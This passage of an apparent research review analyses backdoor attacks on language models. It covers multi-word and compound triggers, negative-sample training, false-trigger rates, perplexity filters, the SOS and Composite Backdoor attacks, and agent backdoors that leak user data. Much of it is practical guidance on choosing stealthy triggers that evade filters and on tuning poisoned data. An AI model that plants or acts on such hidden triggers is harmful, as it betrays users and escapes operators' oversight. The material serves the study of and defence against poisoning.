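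The researchers suggest that negative samples made the toxicity backdoor harder to learn. The comparison can't confirm this, because the one-word and two-word triggers differ in their words as well as in their training. The researchers don't report success rates for the same pairs without negative samples, which would isolate the effect. The choice of words does seem to matter. When one BERT model carried the backdoor for both toxicity and question answering, noun–verb pairs made it label toxic comments "benign" only 53% of the time, compared with 97% for both single nouns and noun–adjective pairs.

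Some of the variation may arise because a second word can improve a weak trigger more than one that already works 99% of the time. When the researchers inserted bare words, rather than whole sentences, into comments, one noun made BERT call a benign comment toxic 49% of the time, and a noun–verb pair did so 93% of the time. They describe this variant as ignoring the logical relation between the words, so it may not have used negative samples. Bare words gave no such gain in question answering, where one noun succeeded 72% of the time and the pairs about 70%.

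Negative samples also leave less tolerance for a weak signal. In the simple score model, suppose that $n$ keys contribute equally. Without negative samples, the threshold can sit at half the full score. With them, it has to lie between the score for $n-1$ keys and the score for all $n$. Halfway between those two, the full trigger clears the threshold by only

$$\frac{1}{2n}$$

of its score. This is a quarter for two keys and a sixth for three. A message that weakens one key's signal is then more likely to stop the backdoor. Training can partly compensate by increasing the weights, so the loss need not be large.

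Training with single-key negative samples can lower the full trigger's success rate much more if the model has trouble detecting one of the keys. *BackdoorVLM* repeats its attacks with these samples. In an attack that used an optimised image patch, the success rate of the text key alone fell from 100% to 9%, while the full trigger still made the model refuse 99% of the time. In the attack with the simple noise patch, the same model refused 82% of the time with both keys and 79% with only the text key, so the backdoor became less successful but still didn't need both keys. This is probably because the model could hardly detect the noise patch, so positive samples and text-only negative samples looked almost the same to it but had different target answers.

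The mix of training examples also affects the result. In a two-key robot backdoor, Syeda and Elmahallawy raised the share of positive samples among the altered examples from 40% to 75%, and the attack success rate rose from 70% to 86% with no activations on single keys. But negative samples do not always prevent activation on partial triggers. On their second dataset, this design activated on partial triggers 46% of the time, slightly more often than on the full trigger (43%).

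In most of these results, the attacker controlled the training. *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit* also covers an attacker who only added poisoned examples, equal to 2.5% of the data, to a user's training set for text completion. Under partial tuning, two-word triggers produced toxic text about 88% of the time and single nouns 82%. The paper does not report how often one word of a pair was enough in this setting, so it is unclear whether the backdoor needed both words.

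## Accidental activation with rare words, common words and word combinations

An attacker who can train a model to require several keys still has to choose the words. *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a dilemma between avoiding detection and avoiding accidental activation. Rare words seldom activate the backdoor by accident but are easy for an operator's filter to find, whereas a natural sentence gets past the filter but can be activated by accident because users often write something similar.

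*Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (Ding, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a backdoor that reacted immediately to a word as common as "the" would ruin clean accuracy. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026) found a similar problem with common words in an eight-billion-parameter language model. The attack succeeded without its trigger 2.3% of the time when the trigger was a rare string and 61.3% when it was a common word. A long rare phrase lowered this rate to 1.0%, but the attack also succeeded less often when the phrase was present, at 28.8% compared with 53.5% for the rare string.

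### Why a rare word stands out

The filter that Yang and colleagues consider deletes one word at a time and measures the perplexity of what remains. Let $T$ be a text of $m$ words, and let $T'$ be the same text without the word $w$, which stood between the words $u$ and $v$. For a simple language model that predicts each word from the one before it, they prove that

$$\text{PPL}(T') \le C\left[\frac{f(w)}{p(u,v)}\right]^{\frac{1}{m-1}}\text{PPL}(T)^{\frac{m}{m-1}}$$

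Here $f(w)$ is the frequency of the deleted word in the language model's training text, $p(u,v)$ is the frequency of $u$ followed directly by $v$, and $C$ is a constant very close to 1. Dividing both sides by the original perplexity shows how far it has to fall:

$$\frac{\text{PPL}(T')}{\text{PPL}(T)} \le C\left[\frac{\text{PPL}(T)\,f(w)}{p(u,v)}\right]^{\frac{1}{m-1}}$$

The right-hand side is smaller when the inserted word is rare, because $f(w)$ is tiny, and when the word splits a familiar phrase, because $p(u,v)$ is large. A word that belongs in its place usually separates two words that rarely appear next to each other, so $p(u,v)$ is small and the formula no longer guarantees that perplexity falls. Yang and colleagues conclude that even a common word will stand out if the attacker inserts it at random, because it still breaks up a normal phrase.

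Suppose a text has a perplexity of 100, and a word with a frequency of one in 100 million splits a pair with a frequency of one in 10,000. The expression in brackets is then 0.01. Deleting the word lowers the perplexity by at least 25% in a message of 17 words, the average length in the Twitter data that Yang and colleagues used. In a film review of 230 words, the guaranteed fall is only 2%. A filter for long texts therefore has more reason to compare the words with one another than to look for a large fall.

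Yang and colleagues' filter uses the language model GPT-2 to measure perplexity and flags the 10% of words in each text whose removal lowers perplexity most. It flagged a rare trigger word 99.96% of the time in IMDB film reviews, but only about 70% of the time in two datasets for detecting toxic language, because those messages already contain unusual words. These rates don't account for false alarms. The filter also flags a tenth of the words in harmless texts, so an operator who deleted every flagged word would damage a lot of ordinary text.

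### Ordinary phrases that activate a sentence trigger

*A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* (2019) compared trigger sentences of five, ten and fifteen words. At poisoning rates of 2% or less, the longest had the highest success rate and the shortest the lowest, which gives attackers a reason to use long triggers. But a long sentence also contains more phrases that other people might write.

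Yang and colleagues planted a backdoor in a BERT model they had trained to tell positive from negative film reviews. The trigger was a fourteen-word sentence about watching a film with friends at a cinema the previous weekend. They then inserted shorter sentences, made from parts of the trigger, into reviews and recorded how often the model gave the target label.

| Inserted text | Clean model | Backdoored model |
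|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | 6.21% | 95.97% |
| Fragment that mentions friends | 6.90% | 94.41% |
| Fragment that mentions last weekend | 6.70% | 92.65% |
| Fragment that mentions the cinema | 5.77% | 39.59% |

Two of the fragments worked almost as well as the full sentence, so the trigger was not compound. Two reworded versions gave a similar split. The one about friends and last weekend activated the backdoor 80.31% of the time, and the one about friends and the cinema 12.31%. The model had apparently learned to react strongly to the weekend phrase and only weakly to the mention of the cinema.

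Yang and colleagues report the average over these five shorter sentences, 63.85%, as the sentence's FTR. This average depends on which fragments a tester picks. It would be 75.55% with only the three in the table, and it was 64.43% with nine. It also weights every fragment equally, although reviewers write some of these phrases much more often than others.

Not every trigger phrase causes this many accidental activations. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes two multi-word triggers that the same training procedure planted in the same family of language models. One trigger was a citation of a technical standard, but the model learned to respond to a single distinctive word in it and also reacted to related citations. The model trained on the other trigger learned a longer pattern of several words and reacted to almost nothing else. The FTR for one sentence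 is therefore a poor guide to the FTR for another.

### Requiring three words

Yang and colleagues address this dilemma with the SOS attack, short for "Stealthy BackdOor Attack with Stable Activation". It uses a few common words from a natural sentence as keys, and trains the model on negative samples that each lack one key so that the backdoor requires all of them. For the film reviews, the three keys were words for the viewer's companions, the place and the time. An attacker can activate the backdoor with any natural sentence that contains all three words, so no word looks out of place.

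The attack starts from a trained, clean classifier and changes only the keys' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent those words in the model's input. A message without any of the keys therefore gets the same answer as before, and any change in accuracy must come from messages that already contain a key. On IMDB, accuracy was 93.49% after the attack, compared with 93.46% for the clean model.

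The table compares the three kinds of trigger on five datasets. "Found" is the share of poisoned messages in which the perplexity filter flagged the trigger.

| Dataset | Rare word: found | Sentence: FTR | Three words: ASR | Three words: FTR | Three words: found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 99.96% | 63.85% | 95.66% | 8.35% | 1.00% |
| Amazon product reviews | 99.48% | 55.23% | 99.98% | 4.11% | 0.16% |
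| Yelp business reviews | 98.28% | 72.02% | 97.18% | 5.50% | 6.68% |
| Twitter, toxic language | 69.60% | 88.00% | 99.97% | 8.89% | 0.09% |
| Jigsaw, toxic language | 70.36% | 99.23% | 98.50% | 10.27% | 1.92% |

The lower FTR came with little loss in attack success or model quality. The three-word backdoors succeeded at most 1.4 percentage points less often than the sentence backdoors, and on Amazon slightly more often. Performance on the ordinary test data stayed within 0.05 points of the clean model on all five datasets. In a separate run on Jigsaw, *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* obtained an ASR of 99.18%.

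On IMDB, four different sentences containing all three trigger words activated the backdoor between 95.66% and 95.80% of the time, so the model had learned the words rather than a fixed phrase.

Yang and colleagues counted the filter as successful if it flagged any one of the three words. Three randomly chosen words would have about a 27% chance of including a flagged one. The filter scored lower than that, so key words inside a natural sentence were less conspicuous than the average word.

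The scores against whole sentences, which were never above 1.16%, are less informative because the filter had to flag more than half of the trigger sentence to succeed. On Twitter, an average message with the ten-word trigger added has 27 words. The filter flags about three of them, but it had to flag six words of the trigger, so it could hardly have succeeded however odd the sentence was.

### Ordinary errors, partial triggers and a fourth key

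Ordinary misclassification accounts for most of the 8.35% on IMDB. The clean model also gave the target label to about 6% to 7% of the reviews with an inserted fragment. On the three fragments that contain one key each, the average was 8.1% for the model with the three-word backdoor and 6.5% for the clean model, so the backdoor added less than two percentage points.

In Yang and colleagues' results for individual fragments, the average FTR was higher with two keys than with one on every dataset, although the gap was often small. It rose from 8.1% to 8.7% on IMDB, from 4.2% to 7.4% on Yelp and from 7.9% to 11.9% on Jigsaw. This fits a model that adds up evidence from the keys. Fragments with one key caused fewer misfires even though the negative samples used in training all contained two of the three keys. An attacker may thus be able to leave the smaller combinations out of the negative samples,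 at least with three keys.

No fragment on any dataset exceeded 13.04%, so these backdoors would stay below the 20% limit that Lian and colleagues use. But a full test would also need the one incomplete combination, out of six, that the five IMDB fragments leave out: the cinema and the weekend without the friends.

Adding a fourth key brought no clear benefit. The FTR rose slightly on four datasets, for example from 8.35% to 9.92% on IMDB, and fell only on Yelp, from 5.50% to 4.05%. The success rate changed by at most 0.7 percentage points. If most of the remaining FTR is ordinary error, adding more keys can't reduce it much.

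Yang and colleagues measured all these rates by inserting fragments into test messages, because a test set may have too few messages that already contain them and because different fragments would naturally occur in different kinds of message. Inserting them makes the comparison fair, but an inserted sentence about a cinema may interrupt a review in a way that a reviewer's own sentence would not.

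### What attention maps can explain

Yang and colleagues examined BERT's attention weights to look for the cause of the misfires. These weights determine how much each position in a text draws on the others. BERT bases its classification on a special position at the start of the text, so they plotted how strongly that position drew on each word in the last of the model's twelve layers.

In the model with the sentence trigger, nearly all the attention went to the trigger sentence rather than the review. When Yang and colleagues inserted only a fragment of the trigger, its words together still received a large share of the attention. They suggest that the backdoor activates by accident when the text contains enough trigger words for the combined attention on them to pass a threshold.

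In the three-word model, by contrast, attention concentrated on the word for the company when all the keys were present. The researchers compare the other two words to catalysts. When they removed any key, the attention map looked like that of a clean model.

These maps show a difference between the two models, but not how the three-word model detects its keys. By the last layer, the attention pattern already depends on whether all three are present, so the model must have combined them earlier. The maps illustrate individual reviews, and a word can receive a lot of attention without determining the answer. A more direct test would block attention to that one key in the last layer over many reviews and check whether the attack still succeeded.

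The maps also don't show which part of the method lowered the FTR. The sentence attack trained the whole model without negative samples and repeated one fixed sentence, whereas SOS trained only the keys' embeddings, used negative samples and placed the keys at random positions. Any of these differences could have contributed. The negative samples are the most likely cause, since they also reduced misfires in the TrojanLM experiments, which compared otherwise similar training with and without them.

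### Survival after further training

Yang and colleagues also trained the backdoored models further on clean data for a related task, using three pairs of datasets. The table shows the success rate on the new task after this training.

| Backdoor planted on | Clean training on | Rare word | Sentence | Three words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | IMDB | 95.65% | 96.06% | 94.23% |
| Yelp | IMDB | 96.15% | 96.01% | 40.21% |
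| Jigsaw | Twitter | 34.39% | 99.97% | 99.94% |

Only the sentence trigger survived in every case. The three-word trigger lost more than half of its effect in one case, and the rare-word trigger did in another. Further training didn't make the three-word backdoors react to fragments of their trigger, and their FTRs stayed between 8.0% and 9.2%.

Yang and colleagues think a large model memorises one fixed sentence more firmly than a set of independent words. This may be true, but it doesn't explain why the three words survived two of the three transfers. They attribute the difference between Amazon and Yelp to Amazon's larger number of film reviews, which makes its data more like IMDB's. They say some swear words in toxic messages contain the same letter groups as the rare-word triggers, so the clean training had a chance to undo the association.

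All three explanations came after the results, and three transfers are too few to test them. Planting the same keys in datasets with more or fewer film reviews could help check the explanation for Amazon and Yelp.

Durability was also hard to predict in newer experiments. Souly and colleagues gave a language model with 6.9 billion parameters a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, then continued training on clean text. The success rate started near 100% and slowly declined, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training. In one model it fell faster at first than in another but was higher after 3,000 steps. The models still behaved normally on similar but wrong triggers. These triggers had only one part, so the experiments did not test whether several keys make a backdoor last longer.

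### How often ordinary messages would activate a two-key backdoor

Suppose that each of two keys occurs in a share $p$ of messages, independently of the other, and that the correct answer is never the attacker's target. The share of messages that activate the backdoor by accident is then

$$p^2\cdot\text{ASR} \;+\; 2p(1-p)\cdot\text{FTR}$$

The first term covers messages that happen to contain both keys, and the second covers messages with exactly one. If each key occurs independently in 1% of messages, 0.01% of messages (one in 10,000) contain both keys and 1.98% contain exactly one. With an FTR of 8%, messages with one key cause false activations in about 0.16% of all traffic, which is about 16 times the rate at which both keys appear by chance.

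A frequency of 1% is realistic for a fairly common word. In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted the conversation rounds in three chat datasets that contained particular words. "Explain" appeared in 5% to 6% of rounds, "python" in 1% to 4%, "penguin" in less than 0.1% and "axolotl" in less than 0.01%. The next table gives the expected numbers per million messages for keys of different frequency, assuming an FTR of 8% and an ASR of 100%.

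| Frequency of each key | Messages with both keys | Messages with exactly one | False activations from one key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,500 | 95,000 | 7,600 |
| 1% | 100 | 19,800 | 1,584 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1,998 | 160 |

Rarer keys reduce both kinds of accident, but they reduce chance co-occurrence much faster, so single keys cause a growing share of the false activations. The two kinds are equally common when the FTR is about half the frequency of a key. If each key occurs in 1% of messages, the FTR would have to fall to roughly 0.5% before chance co-occurrence caused as many false activations as single keys.

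Part of an 8% FTR may be ordinary error, as it was on IMDB, where the backdoor added 1.7 percentage points. If the backdoor added the same amount here, single keys would cause about 330 extra wrong answers per million messages instead of 1,584. That is still more than three times the 100 messages in which both keys appear by chance. Users would find these extra errors hard to notice, because the same model misclassifies more than 6% of reviews anyway.

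Adding a key can increase accidental activations. If three independent keys each appear in 1% of messages, all three occur together in only one message in a million, but 2.97% of messages contain one or two of them. With two keys, only 1.98% of messages contain just one. If the FTR stays at 8%, the third key therefore raises false activations from incomplete triggers from 0.16% to 0.24% of all messages. An extra key lowers the total only if it also lowers the FTR, and the fourth key that Yang and colleagues tested mostly did not lower it.

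Accidental activation is more common when the keys tend to occur together. Suppose again that each key occurs in 1% of messages, but that 20% of the messages with one key also contain the other. Both keys then occur in 0.2% of messages, twenty times as many as if they were independent, while messages with exactly one key fall to 1.6%. The total rate of accidental activation rises to about 0.33%, and most of it now comes from the complete trigger. Training with negative samples can't prevent these activations, because the attacker intended the backdoor to activate when both keys are present.

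Trigger words that fit naturally into one sentence, such as "friends", "cinema" and "weekend", are likely to activate the backdoor by accident because people often use them together. An attacker could choose words from unrelated subjects, which would seldom appear together by chance, but a message containing them all might look strange.

### Trigger length in tool-using agents

Measurements from April 2026 show how false activation in larger models changes with the number of trigger words. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* tests three language models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, that can call tools such as a web search. Each trigger is a set of one to five subject-specific words that can appear anywhere in a request. The researchers measured activation on 1,000 requests containing the trigger for each combination of model and subject, and false activation on 5,000 general requests.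 The table gives averages over the models and, for activation, over three subjects.

| Words in the trigger | Activation with the full trigger | False activation | False activations per 5,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.4% | 1.0% | 50 |
| 2 | 96.6% | 0.27% | 13 |
| 3 | 97.4% | 0.17% | 8 |
| 4 | 98.0% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 5 | 98.4% | 0.1% | 5 |

Adding a second word produced most of the improvement. After the third word, the results differ by only a few requests in 5,000, which is too few to show whether five words are better than four.

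These rates are not FTRs, because the researchers did not insert incomplete triggers into the requests. The clean training examples contained no trigger words at all, so the models were never trained to ignore a single key. The rise in activation with longer triggers may be a sign of this. If each word raises the chance of activation even without the rest of the set, more words make activation more likely. A model with a two-word trigger in this experiment could still react to one of the words, and general requests would rarely reveal it.

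The test requests were general, which probably kept the figures for accidental activation low. The researchers selected words that were more than ten times as frequent in text about the subject as on the general web, so people who use an assistant for that subject would mention them far more often than people making general requests.

The researchers also preferred words that occur together. They measured this by pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how many times more often two words appear together than they would by chance:

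$$\text{PMI}(A,B)=\log\frac{P(A,B)}{P(A)\,P(B)}$$

They required a value above 2, which means the words appear together more than four times as often as chance predicts if the logarithm is base 2, or more than seven times as often if it is natural. In text on the subject, a calculation that treats the keys as independent would therefore underestimate how often the complete trigger appears by accident.

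The backdoors had little effect on general ability. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation scored out of ten, the original models scored 7.89, 8.05 and 8.21, and each lost 0.07 points, or about 0.9%, when backdoored. The loss is probably real, because the original models' scores varied by only 0.03 to 0.05 points between runs. Each model has one backdoored score rather than one for each trigger length, so the results don't show whether longer triggers reduce quality more.

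## Keys spread across the parts of a prompt: success, false activation and accuracy

In the word experiments so far, all the keys could appear in one sentence. But a prompt for a language model often has separate parts, such as an instruction describing the task and an input containing the text to work on. An attacker can put a key in each part, which Huang and colleagues call a Composite Backdoor Attack, or CBA.

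The instruction and the input often come from different people. A company may write one instruction for every request while its customers supply the inputs, so an outsider who controls only the input can supply only one of the keys. Huang and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit this by choosing a voice assistant's name as the instruction key. The assistant's maker would probably put that name in every prompt, so the input key alone would activate the backdoor in that product, and the backdoor would stay inactive everywhere else.

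### Datasets, models and training goal

The text experiments use three datasets. Emotion contains short messages with six labels, and the attacker's target label is "joy". Twitter contains tweets labelled hateful or normal, and the target is "normal". Alpaca contains about 52,000 varied instructions with written answers, and the attacker wants the backdoored model to end its answer with a fixed sentence that includes a link. The keys are common English words, and each can appear anywhere in its own part of the prompt. In Emotion and Twitter, the instruction is always the same sentence apart from the key.

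Huang and colleagues planted the backdoor in five open models with six to seven billion parameters: LLaMA-7B, LLaMA2-7B, OPT-6.7B, GPT-J-6B and BLOOM-7B. They trained the models with QLoRA, which keeps a compressed copy of the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Training minimized the sum of the three average errors described earlier, one each for ordinary prompts, positive samples and negative samples.

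Read literally, this sum gives each average equal weight, so a few hundred positive samples would count as much as the whole original dataset. The training probably pooled all the examples instead, because Huang and colleagues balance the positive and negative samples by changing the size of the negative sets. A set's size affects its influence only if the examples are pooled.

### How many wrong placements there are

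Suppose that a prompt has $n$ parts and the trigger has $n$ keys, one intended for each part. Each key can sit in any of the $n$ parts or be absent, which gives it $n+1$ options, so there are $(n+1)^n$ arrangements of all the keys. One of these is the full trigger and one is the ordinary prompt with no keys. The number of wrong placements is therefore

$$(n+1)^n-2$$

Assuming no key appears twice, this number is 7 for two keys, 62 for three and 623 for four. It is only 2, 6 and 14 when each key has a fixed place.

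When a prompt has two keys, one can appear alone in its own part (two arrangements) or in the other part (two more), both can be in the instruction, both can be in the input, or they can swap places. Huang and colleagues tested all seven arrangements but trained on only five. They left out the two with a single key in the wrong part because models trained on fewer kinds of negative sample already ignored it.

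The paper also tests versions with two keys in one part or in both (three or four in all), and the success rate in LLaMA2-7B stayed close to 100%. Three keys in two parts can be placed wrongly in $3^3-2=25$ ways and four keys in 79, but the paper gives no false triggered rates for these versions, so it's possible that only some of the keys were needed to activate them.

### What a "3%" attack adds to the training data

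Let $\eta$ be the number of positive samples as a share of the original dataset, and let $\alpha$ be the size of each negative set relative to the positive one. With five negative sets, the altered examples amount to

$$\eta\,(1+5\alpha)$$

of the original data. Huang and colleagues report $\eta$ as the poisoning rate and normally set $\alpha$ to 1, so an attack at "3%" adds altered examples equal to 18% of the training set. For Emotion, with its 16,000 training messages, that is 480 positive and 2,400 negative samples. They make up about 15% of the enlarged dataset of 18,880.

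Covering all 62 wrong placements of three keys with 480 samples each would take 29,760 negative samples, nearly twice the original data. An attacker could probably skip many of these placements, as two of the seven proved unnecessary here. But the attacker would have to find out which ones. Huang and colleagues say that dividing a prompt into too many parts makes it hard to prevent every kind of false activation.

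### Success at 3% and failure at 1%

The backdoor mentioned earlier, with 100% success and FTRs of at most 2.06%, was in a LLaMA-7B model trained on Emotion with 3% positive samples. The clean model had rates of up to 2.97% on the seven wrong placements, so the backdoor caused no measurable false activation. The backdoored model was 93.03% accurate on ordinary messages, compared with 91.97% for the clean model.

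At 1%, with 160 positive and 800 negative samples, the ASR was 28.10%. The clean model scored 16.50% on the same messages, so the backdoor changed the answer for about 14% of the remaining messages. The input key alone produced "joy" for 16.73% of the messages whose true label was different, so adding the instruction key made little or no difference.

The other four models did better at 1%, with success rates between 53% and 82%. At 10%, all five models had success rates close to 100% on all three datasets, with FTRs near zero.

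### One key compared with two at the same rate

Huang and colleagues also planted backdoors that used just one of the two keys. The table gives success rates on Emotion at equal rates of positive samples.

| Model | Both keys, 1% | Instruction key, 1% | Input key, 1% | Both keys, 3% | Instruction key, 3% | Input key, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 28.10% | 16.70% | 92.40% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 99.50% |
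| LLaMA2-7B | 65.35% | 99.90% | 88.60% | 90.03% | 100.00% | 97.90% |
| OPT-6.7B | 53.23% | 100.00% | 92.10% | 99.93% | 100.00% | 96.30% |
| GPT-J-6B | 81.50% | 100.00% | 98.40% | 96.17% | 100.00% | 88.80% |
| BLOOM-7B | 75.17% | 98.10% | 94.60% | 94.47% | 99.70% | 97.40% |

The extra key lowered the success rate substantially only when positive samples were scarce. With 1% positive samples, the compound backdoor's success rate in the last four models was 17 to 39 percentage points lower than that of the weaker single key. At 3%, it was within eight points of the weaker key's rate, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. At 10%, every attack in the comparison succeeded at least 99.67% of the time.

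Unusually, LLaMA-7B did not learn the instruction key at 1%, even as the only trigger. Its rate of 16.70% was practically the same as the clean model's. A compound trigger that depended on that key could hardly have worked.

"Equal rates" also refers only to the positive samples. The compound attack used five negative samples for each positive one, so it needed far more altered data than the single-key attacks that outperformed it.

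### Training with too few negative samples

The weak result at 1% comes from the negative samples rather than from the second key itself. Huang and colleagues repeated the LLaMA-7B attack with no negative samples, and then with only the two kinds that contain a single key in its assigned part of the prompt. The next table gives the success rate, then the highest FTR among the seven wrong placements.

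| Positive samples | No negatives | Two kinds of negative | Five kinds of negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.87% / 99.80% | 39.60% / 27.72% | 28.10% / 16.73% |
| 3% | 99.97% / 99.96% | 100.00% / 54.21% | 100.00% / 2.06% |
| 5% | 89.70% / 87.15% | 99.90% / 34.68% | 98.30% / 0.71% |
| 10% | 100.00% / 100.00% | 99.97% / 44.25% | 99.93% / 1.74% |

Positive samples alone gave an ASR of 99.87% at the lowest rate, but the resulting backdoor needed only one key. The input key activated it 99.72% of the time without the instruction key, while the instruction key alone, placed in the instruction, activated it 1.54% of the time. The input key also worked 84.74% of the time when placed in the instruction, where it had never appeared in training.

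This fits the explanation that the model relies on the key it learns more easily. When each key was used as a single trigger at 1%, the input key succeeded in LLaMA-7B and the instruction key failed. GPT-J-6B learned the instruction key slightly better at 1% and clearly better at 3%, and the instruction key was the one that misfired alone in the full attack with 1% positive samples, at a rate of 32.94%. But two models are weak evidence. In the full attack at 1%, the input key misfired most in LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-30B, while the instruction key misfired most in LLaMA-13B. It seems unlikely that the easier key would change twice within one model family, so chance in training may partly determine which key misfires.

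With the two single-key negative sets added at 10%, neither key alone caused more than 3.04% false activations, whichever part it was in. Putting both keys in the instruction still activated the backdoor 44.25% of the time, and putting both in the input did so 22.62% of the time. Swapping the two keys activated it only 3.01% of the time, so Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the model is not very sensitive to the position of the keys seems only partly right. One key is still in its proper place when both share a part, but neither is after a swap. The model behaves as if both keys count towards a threshold for activating the backdoor, and a key counts for more in its proper place.

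*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) supports the weaker claim that position matters little unless training makes it matter. In its backdoored models, success barely changed when the trigger moved to another place in the prompt. Alternative words not used as triggers in training also activated the backdoors. Huang and colleagues only moved or removed their exact keys, so their FTRs don't show whether similar words would activate the backdoor too. In Emotion and Twitter, where the instruction is otherwise always the same, a model might learn to react to any unfamiliar word in the instruction.

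### How much the negative samples cost

Huang and colleagues varied the size of the negative sets in GPT-J-6B with 3% positive samples. The instruction key alone activated the backdoor 35.11% of the time at half the normal size ($\alpha=0.5$) and 3.44% of the time at the normal size ($\alpha=1$). Larger negative sets could slightly lower the success rate, and beyond $\alpha=1$ the results fluctuated without a clear gain.

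The number of negative samples may matter more than their ratio to the positive ones. GPT-J-6B was trained on 240 samples of each negative kind in the half-size run and 480 in the normal one. In the run with 1% positive samples, it was trained on 160 of each kind. That kept the normal ratio, but the model still misfired on the instruction key about a third of the time.

At every poisoning rate, a third of the altered prompts with the input key in its proper place are positive samples, which have the attacker's answer. The other two thirds are negative samples, which keep the correct answer. Until the model has learned to combine the keys, its best guess on seeing the input key is therefore the correct answer. Raising the rate from 1% to 3% gives it 480 examples of the combination to learn from instead of 160.

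Adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. A copy of the original model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the trained copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned the name and to none that didn't. In the first training set, the name and the number task always occurred together, so nothing in the data linked German to the name in particular. In the added lists, the task appeared without the name, so the name now distinguished the lists written under the German instruction from the rest.

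In CBA, the 16,000 ordinary messages already show the model the difference between prompts with and without keys. The negative samples teach it to distinguish one key from two. Because these samples contain keys, they also push the model away from the attacker's answer, which may be why they lowered success at 1%, whereas the added number lists raised it. In both cases, the poisoning rate is a poor guide to success. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, Clarke and colleagues got no German answers when none or all of the examples were poisoned, and the highest rate, 58.7%, when 30% were poisoned.

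### Accuracy on ordinary messages and the quality of written answers

The 1.06-percentage-point gain in accuracy for LLaMA-7B at 3% could be due to chance, since the test used 1,000 messages. But Huang and colleagues trained 15 backdoored LLaMA models of three sizes, and every one scored higher than the clean model of its size, by 0.06 to 2.87 points.

The negative samples may be responsible, since they are extra copies of training messages with correct labels. Averaged over the four rates in the last table, LLaMA-7B's accuracy was 91.6% with no negative samples, 92.5% with two kinds and 93.2% with five. However, each size has only one clean model, and if that model happened to score slightly low, all five backdoored models of that size would look better. A fairer comparison would train the clean model on the same number of extra, correctly labelled messages.

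The results do not include accuracy on messages with one key. The FTR counts only false "joy" answers, so it would not change if a single key made the model confuse anger with fear.

For Alpaca, which asks for written answers, Huang and colleagues measured ordinary performance with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. The backdoored models scored close to the clean ones, which shows that they kept their factual knowledge and could still pick the right option. But the attack changes the end of a written answer, and MMLU doesn't test writing, so a model could score just as well and still write worse answers, for example shorter or less relevant ones. MT-Bench, which *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* uses, suits this purpose better because it scores whole replies in a conversation. Neither test examines the text before the attacker's sentence in a triggered answer,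 where a user might also notice something wrong.

### Erratic results in the larger models

The next table shows success rates and highest FTRs for the three sizes of LLaMA on Emotion.

| Positive samples | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28.10% / 16.73% | 70.00% / 24.40% | 50.77% / 39.38% |
| 3% | 100.00% / 2.06% | 89.90% / 3.56% | 96.53% / 2.93% |
| 5% | 98.30% / 0.71% | 99.97% / 1.50% | 50.27% / 0.87% |
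| 10% | 99.93% / 1.74% | 98.17% / 2.69% | 100.00% / 1.19% |
| 15% | 100.00% / 2.10% | 99.67% / 2.53% | 99.83% / 1.03% |

Lian and colleagues propose calling a backdoor compound if it succeeds at least 80% of the time with the full trigger and at most 20% of the time without it. 11 of these 15 backdoors meet both thresholds. The other four are the three at 1% and LLaMA-30B at 5%. LLaMA-30B's success rate fell from 96.53% to 50.27% when the attackers added more positive and negative samples, then rose to 100% when they added still more.

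Huang and colleagues suggest that at low rates a model can overlearn the negative samples and treat the keys as a sign that the backdoor should stay inactive. Their results give a reason to doubt this. LLaMA-7B also dipped without any negative samples, scoring 99.97% at 3%, 89.70% at 5% and 100% at 10%. Of the seven models in the main series, five did worse at 5% than at 3%, including BLOOM-7B, which fell from 94.47% to 76.70%. If the researchers used the same random selection of messages for every model, which they do not specify, an unlucky selection at 5% could have affected them all.

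Differences between training runs could also explain the big swings. The researchers evaluated each model three times and averaged the results, but they do not report training any model more than once. Repeating the evaluation reduces random variation in the test, such as where the keys land in a message, but not the effect of any peculiarity in the trained model. The sample size does not explain the big swings, since with 1,000 messages, sampling error would move a rate near 50% by only about three percentage points either way.

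Success rates for other backdoors vary a lot from run to run. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text that included poisoned documents, then turned them into agents that issue commands on a user's computer. Three runs of a 1.7-billion-parameter model with different random seeds gave success rates from 24.4% to 83.5%. If CBA varies even half as much at low rates, a single run at 5% is weak evidence of the success rate another attacker would get.

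The small sample makes the FTRs imprecise. A clean ASR of about 16% implies that roughly 840 of the 1,000 messages have a true label other than joy. With 840 messages, a measured rate of 2% has a margin of error of about one percentage point in either direction. In the earlier example, where each key occurs in 1% of messages, an FTR of about 0.5% was enough for single keys to cause as many accidental activations as chance appearances of the full trigger. These tests are too small to show whether a CBA model stays below that level.

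### Do larger models need more poisoned data?

Huang and colleagues conclude from the LLaMA results that larger models are harder to attack. LLaMA-7B reached stable success with 3% positive samples, while they judge that LLaMA-13B needed at least 5% and LLaMA-30B 10%. They reason that a larger model has more parameters to adjust and so needs more examples to memorise the backdoor.

The table only weakly supports this. The smallest model had the lowest success rate at 1%, and the largest did better than the middle one at 3%. The evidence for 10% is a single drop in LLaMA-30B at 5%, which a second training run might not have reproduced.

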